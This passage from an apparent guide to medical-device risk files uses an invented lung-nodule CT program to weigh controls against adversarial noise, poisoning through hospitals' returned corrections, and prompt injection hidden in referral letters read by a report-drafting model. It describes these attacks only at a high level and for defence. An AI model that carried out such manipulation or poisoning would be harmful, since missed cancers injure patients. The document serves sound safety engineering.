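| Detection | Would someone notice before the patient is harmed? | FDA's 2025 draft on why users miss changes in performance |
| Scale | How many patients and hospitals could one attack affect? | FDA's request for a multi-patient harm view |
| Net effect | Would the added control prevent more harm than it causes? | FDA's advice that security controls should not create safety risks |

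A threat with no path to injury can stay out of the safety file, although it may belong in the security file. If conventional controls block every realistic path to injury, the threat stays in the safety file but needs no AI-specific control. If a path remains open, detection and scale indicate how much harm the threat could do, and the choice of additional control depends on their net effect.

### Applying the tests to a nodule program

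Suppose a program labels chest CT scans as clear or suspicious for lung nodules. A nodule is a small spot that is usually harmless but can be an early cancer. The model is locked, the manufacturer signs its updates, the hospital restricts access to its image archive, and a radiologist reads every scan.

All the following figures are invented. The hospital scans 20,000 patients a year, and 2% of them (400) have a nodule that needs follow-up. The program's sensitivity, the share of these nodules it finds, is 90%. An intruder adds faint noise to every scan, which cuts sensitivity to 60%. Radiologists catch 85% of the nodules the program misses.

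The 90% is close to the 86% sensitivity of a commercial program tested on 990 scans in *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*. None of the 29 lesions the program missed or underrated was a cancer treated during the study, and all 29 counted as negative under newer criteria. A missed nodule can still lead to harm if the radiologist also overlooks it and it is a cancer that grows untreated. But many missed nodules are not cancers, so the safety team has to estimate the chance of injury (P2) separately.

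Pal and colleagues note that an attacker would have to change scans before the program reads them, compromise the systems that process them, or alter them in transit. In this hospital, that attacker would be an archive administrator or an intruder on the network. FDA assumes a hostile network, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the intruder. Pal and colleagues left the question of whether their attack carries over to independently trained models for later work. Other attacks have done so, which makes secrecy a weak protection for this model.

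Conventional controls could block these routes, but they may not be switched on. One archive supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not enable encryption because it was "not common practice". The standard file format for scans had a place for a digital signature, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use one. Those findings date from 2019, so the manufacturer has to check whether its own customers use these controls. FDA wants manufacturers to control risks for the least secure network they expect their devices to be used on.

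The existing controls therefore leave a gap, but a conventional control can close it. The program can reject scans that lack a valid signature from the scanner. If an old scanner can't sign scans, the program can get its copy directly from the scanner over an encrypted, authenticated connection, so that the copy doesn't pass through the archive.

### Will the radiologist notice?

The assumed 85% catch rate may be too high. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with and without results they believed came from AI. The researchers had chosen these results and labelled four cancers as normal. Radiologists failed to recommend follow-up for these cancers 2.7% of the time without the false results and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with them, depending on how the results were presented.

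The analysis covers only five radiologists and four wrongly cleared cancers, and the readers knew that no patient depended on them. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an effect in the same direction among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Choosing a category is a different task from spotting a nodule, so these figures can't replace the 85%, but they are a good reason to measure it.

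If radiologists failed to catch 33% of the program's misses instead of 15%, its 40 misses a year would leave about 13 nodules overlooked instead of six, even without an attack. The manufacturer should therefore run a reader study that includes deliberately wrong outputs, as well as comparing radiologists' average accuracy with and without the program.

Changing how the AI's results are displayed may help. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the 33.0% fell to 20.7% when the supposed AI drew a box around suspicious areas on the scans it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that boxes save readers effort, which they can then spend on the scans without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Boxes are still worth testing because they don't make the model less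 sensitive.

Radiologists can also reveal an attack by correcting the program. They would catch about three nodules that it had missed in an ordinary month, and about 11 during the attack. If the hospital raised an alarm at eight or more missed nodules in a month, it would detect the attack within a month about 88% of the time and have a false alarm in about one month in 110. The hospital would have to record each correction and send the counts to the manufacturer. The alarm would not detect an attack on one chosen patient, which adds at most one to the count.

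The scale of this attack is one hospital. An intruder could use the same noise at other hospitals, but would have to break into each one's network.

### When adversarial training would pay

Suppose the manufacturer is also considering adversarial training, an AI-specific control, and that it stops the attack completely but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 88%. Earlier tests showed losses of this size and larger.

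| | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attack all year | Adversarially trained model, attacked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Nodules the program misses | 40 | 160 | 48 |
| Nodules still missed after review | 6 | 24 | 7.2 |

A year-long attack causes 120 extra misses by the program, of which 18 remain after review. Adversarial training causes eight extra misses every year, whether or not there is an attack, and 1.2 of these remain after review. The training reduces the expected number of missed nodules only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1.2 ÷ 18, or about 7%. If monitoring ends the attack within a month, only 1.5 misses remain after review, and the break-even chance rises to 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 80%.

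The number of scans, the share with nodules and the radiologists' catch rate all cancel out, provided radiologists catch both kinds of miss equally well. The break-even chance is:

p = c ÷ (a × s × t)

Here c is the amount by which the training reduces sensitivity and a is the amount by which the attack reduces it, both in percentage points. s is the share of the attack's effect that the training prevents, and t is the fraction of a year that the attack lasts. For the year-long attack, p is 2 ÷ (30 × 1 × 1), or about 0.07.

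The value of s is especially doubtful, because *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* cites work showing that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. If adversarial training prevented only half the damage, the break-even chance would be 13% for a year-long attack. For a month-long attack it would be 160%, so the hospital would have to suffer more than one attack a year on average to break even.

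Radiologists may also catch the two kinds of miss at different rates. An attack can hide large, obvious nodules, which a radiologist is likely to see anyway. The nodules that the program misses because of adversarial training are probably faint ones near the limit of what it can detect. If radiologists caught 95% of the nodules hidden by the attack but only 70% of those missed because of the training, a year-long attack would leave six missed nodules and the training would leave 2.4. The break-even chance would then be 40%.

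Adversarial training could also leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. In *No Surprises*, Liu and Setio (2020) added artificial nodules and manipulated scans to the training data of a lung nodule detector, and its performance on real CT scans improved. The artificial nodules may account for some of that gain. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) also reports several medical tasks in which adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean images. If c is zero or negative, the training is worthwhile however rare attacks are. The manufacturer therefore has to train both versions and compare them before it can reject adversarial training for reducing accuracy.

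### Deciding without a probability

To use this calculation, a manufacturer has to judge whether the yearly chance of an attack is above 7% or 80%, and security risk assessors avoid estimating that kind of likelihood. A manufacturer that wrote "2% a year" in its file would have no evidence for the number.

The hospital could assume the worst and set the probability of an attack to one. Applied consistently, that assumption favours signed scans over adversarial training, because signed scans expose both faint noise and convincing forgeries. Adversarial training would prevent 18 missed nodules a year and cause 1.2, but only if the attacker kept using faint noise. An attacker who is certain to strike would probably also react to the defence, and could use the same access to switch to forgeries, which adversarial training does not stop. When Mirsky and colleagues removed cancers from scans, radiologists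 who didn't know about the tampering judged 94% of those patients healthy. If the attacker switched, the hospital would still miss the extra 1.2 nodules a year and suffer the attack as well.

A better approach is to begin with controls that don't reduce sensitivity. Signature checks, encrypted connections and counts of corrections have a break-even chance of about zero. They cost money and may create other problems, such as a delay when a valid scan fails its check, but the manufacturer can test for these problems without guessing how often attacks will happen. It needs to estimate the likelihood of an attack only for controls that would themselves harm patients.

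With a break-even figure for those controls, the team only has to judge whether an attack is more likely than the threshold, not how likely it is. Suppose the manufacturer has 200 customers like this hospital. All of them would lose sensitivity to adversarial training, so for the training to be worthwhile, about 13 would have to suffer a year-long attack every year, or 160 a month-long one. An absence of reported attacks proves little, but attacks on 160 of 200 hospitals every year would be hard to overlook, so the team can reasonably reject adversarial training if monitoring works. Without monitoring, 13 hospitals a year is still a lot, but the team can be less confident in rejecting the training.

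This threshold does reintroduce likelihood, as a security specialist could object. But a team that rejects the training without any calculation has also judged attacks to be rare. The threshold makes that judgement explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it. The manufacturer should record the judgement as an assumption, not as P1.

For this locked program, the decision is to add signed scans or a direct scanner connection, count corrections every month, and leave out adversarial training.

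### If the program learns from hospitals' data

Now suppose the 200 hospitals send scans and radiologists' corrections back to the manufacturer, which uses them to retrain the model every six months. The path to harm is the same, but many more people can influence the model. Anyone with permission to enter corrections can mark a nodule as healthy tissue, and neither access control nor signed scans will prevent this.

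False labels will also occur without an attacker. At an 85% catch rate, the program and the radiologist both miss six nodules a year at each hospital. If those scans come back labelled as clear, they will train the next version to repeat the mistake. A year-long attack that added faint noise to one hospital's scans would raise its number of missed nodules to 24, so manipulated inputs can become poisoned training data.

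Suppose poisoning lowers the new version's sensitivity by one percentage point at every hospital. Each hospital would have only four more program misses a year, too few for its staff to notice, but 200 hospitals would have 800, of which 120 would remain after review. FDA's 2025 draft gives other reasons why users may overlook a change, including highly automated use and follow-up by a different clinician. The manufacturer could detect the change more easily by pooling the hospitals' correction counts. The monthly total would rise from about 567 to 623, a larger increase than chance would usually produce.

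AI-specific controls are justified here. Provenance records and separate tests for each patient group don't reduce sensitivity, so the manufacturer can adopt them without estimating the likelihood of an attack. A cap on each hospital's share of the data might discard useful scans. If the cap lowered sensitivity by 0.1 points and prevented the whole one-point loss for a year, its expected benefit would equal its harm at a 10% yearly chance of poisoning. That 10% is the chance that anyone at any of 200 hospitals corrupts the data, which is about one in 2,000 for each hospital, far below the 7% needed to justify adversarial training. The cap also helps against honest mistakes, which are probably more common than sabotage.

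### If the program writes the report

In a third version, a generative model drafts the radiology report from the scan, the referral letter and earlier reports. If the model wrongly writes "no suspicious nodule", the same cancer could be missed. An attacker no longer needs access to the archive, because anyone who writes a referral letter can include a hidden instruction. An attacker could also use the scan. Chang reports that an attacker with full access to a medical model that answers questions about images could steer it to a chosen wrong answer in 59.0% of attempts on CT scans and 76.3% on X-rays.

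Signing the scans protects only the image. The radiologist remains the main protection against a malicious letter, and may be less effective than before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept an automated recommendation, although none of the studies it covers had tested this directly. The manufacturer therefore can't carry over the 85% from the version that only labelled scans. It needs a new reader study in which some drafts contain planted omissions.

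A malicious letter usually affects one patient, but malicious text in a clinic's letter template could affect hundreds. An unannounced change to the underlying language model could weaken the defences at every hospital on the same day.

This version needs an AI-specific control even if the hospital's security is excellent. The manufacturer could have the original nodule program fill in the findings and let the language model write only the surrounding text, with no ability to remove a finding. It could also withhold the letter from the part of the system that interprets the scan. Neither measure changes the nodule program's sensitivity. But withholding the letter could hide an earlier cancer that should affect how the radiologist interprets a small nodule, so the report should show that history separately, copied from the patient's record.

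### The entry in the risk file

For the original locked program, the entry for manipulated scans might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An intruder adds faint noise to CT scans before the program reads them |
| Sequence of events | The program labels the scan clear, the radiologist overlooks the nodule, and nobody arranges follow-up |
| Harm and severity | Delayed treatment of lung cancer; catastrophic, because the delay can cause death |
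| Exploitability before new controls | High, assuming that the attacker controls the hospital network |
| Existing controls | Restricted archive access, signed program updates, a radiologist who reads every scan |
| Added controls | Signed scans or a direct encrypted connection to the scanner; monthly counts of corrections |
| Exploitability after new controls | Low; the attacker needs the scanner itself or its signing key |
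| Control rejected | Adversarial training, which lowered sensitivity from 90% to 88% in testing |
| Assumption behind the rejection | Fewer than 80% of hospitals suffer a month-long attack each year |
| Evidence | Test with altered scans, reader study with planted errors, comparison of the two models, survey of customers' scanners |
| Residual risk | Acceptable under the criteria in the risk management plan; an attack on one patient through a compromised scanner remains possible |

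The entry still lists the threat, with one control rejected. To leave out a whole threat, the manufacturer needs a different kind of reason, based on a fact about the device that a reviewer can check. The manufacturer would also have to know if that fact changed.

| Threat left out of the safety file | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model reads only pixel values and can output only "clear" or "suspicious" | Adding a language model or any text input |
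| Membership inference | It could reveal that someone's scan was in the training set, but the team found no path to injury; the security file covers it | A plausible account of how the disclosure would injure someone |
| Poisoning through customers' data | The model is locked, and no customer's scan reaches the training set | Any plan to retrain on returned scans |

The last row excludes only one route. The original training data still need their own entry.

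FDA recommends a traceable link from the threat model through the risk assessment to the test results. A reviewer who reads "signed scans" in the entry should be able to find the test in which the program rejected an altered scan. If the manufacturer sells several versions, the file also has to show which hospitals have the signature check, since those that haven't installed the update still face the original risk.

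### When to reopen the decision

FDA wants manufacturers to update their security files when they learn of new threats, vulnerabilities or adverse effects. For the nodule program, one such threat would be a published attack that works on independently trained CT models, because an attacker would no longer need any knowledge of the program's own model. A stolen scanner key would immediately undermine the main control. An alarm from the correction counts should start an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a new scanner. The manufacturer should also repeat the comparison whenever a new training method may reduce sensitivity less, since the case against adversarial training rests partly on that loss.

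A change in how the hospital works can be just as important and is easier to miss, because the software stays the same. In the Stockholm study, the program correctly cleared 489 of the 990 scans, which the researchers describe as a potential 49% reduction in workload. A hospital under pressure might have radiologists read only the scans the program flags as suspicious.

In the invented hospital, nobody would then catch the program's misses. A year-long attack would leave 120 extra nodules undetected instead of 18, and ordinary misses would rise from six to 40. The correction counts would fall to zero, because no one would be reading the scans that contained the program's mistakes. Monitoring could no longer end an attack within a month, so the break-even chance for adversarial training would drop from 80% back to 7%. The manufacturer should state in the instructions that the program's safety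 depends on a radiologist reading every scan, and should treat a sudden fall in corrections as a warning sign. A hospital that wants to stop reading every cleared scan could have a radiologist read a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. Reading one cleared scan in ten would be expected to reveal only about one missed nodule during a month of attack, compared with about one every three months in normal use.
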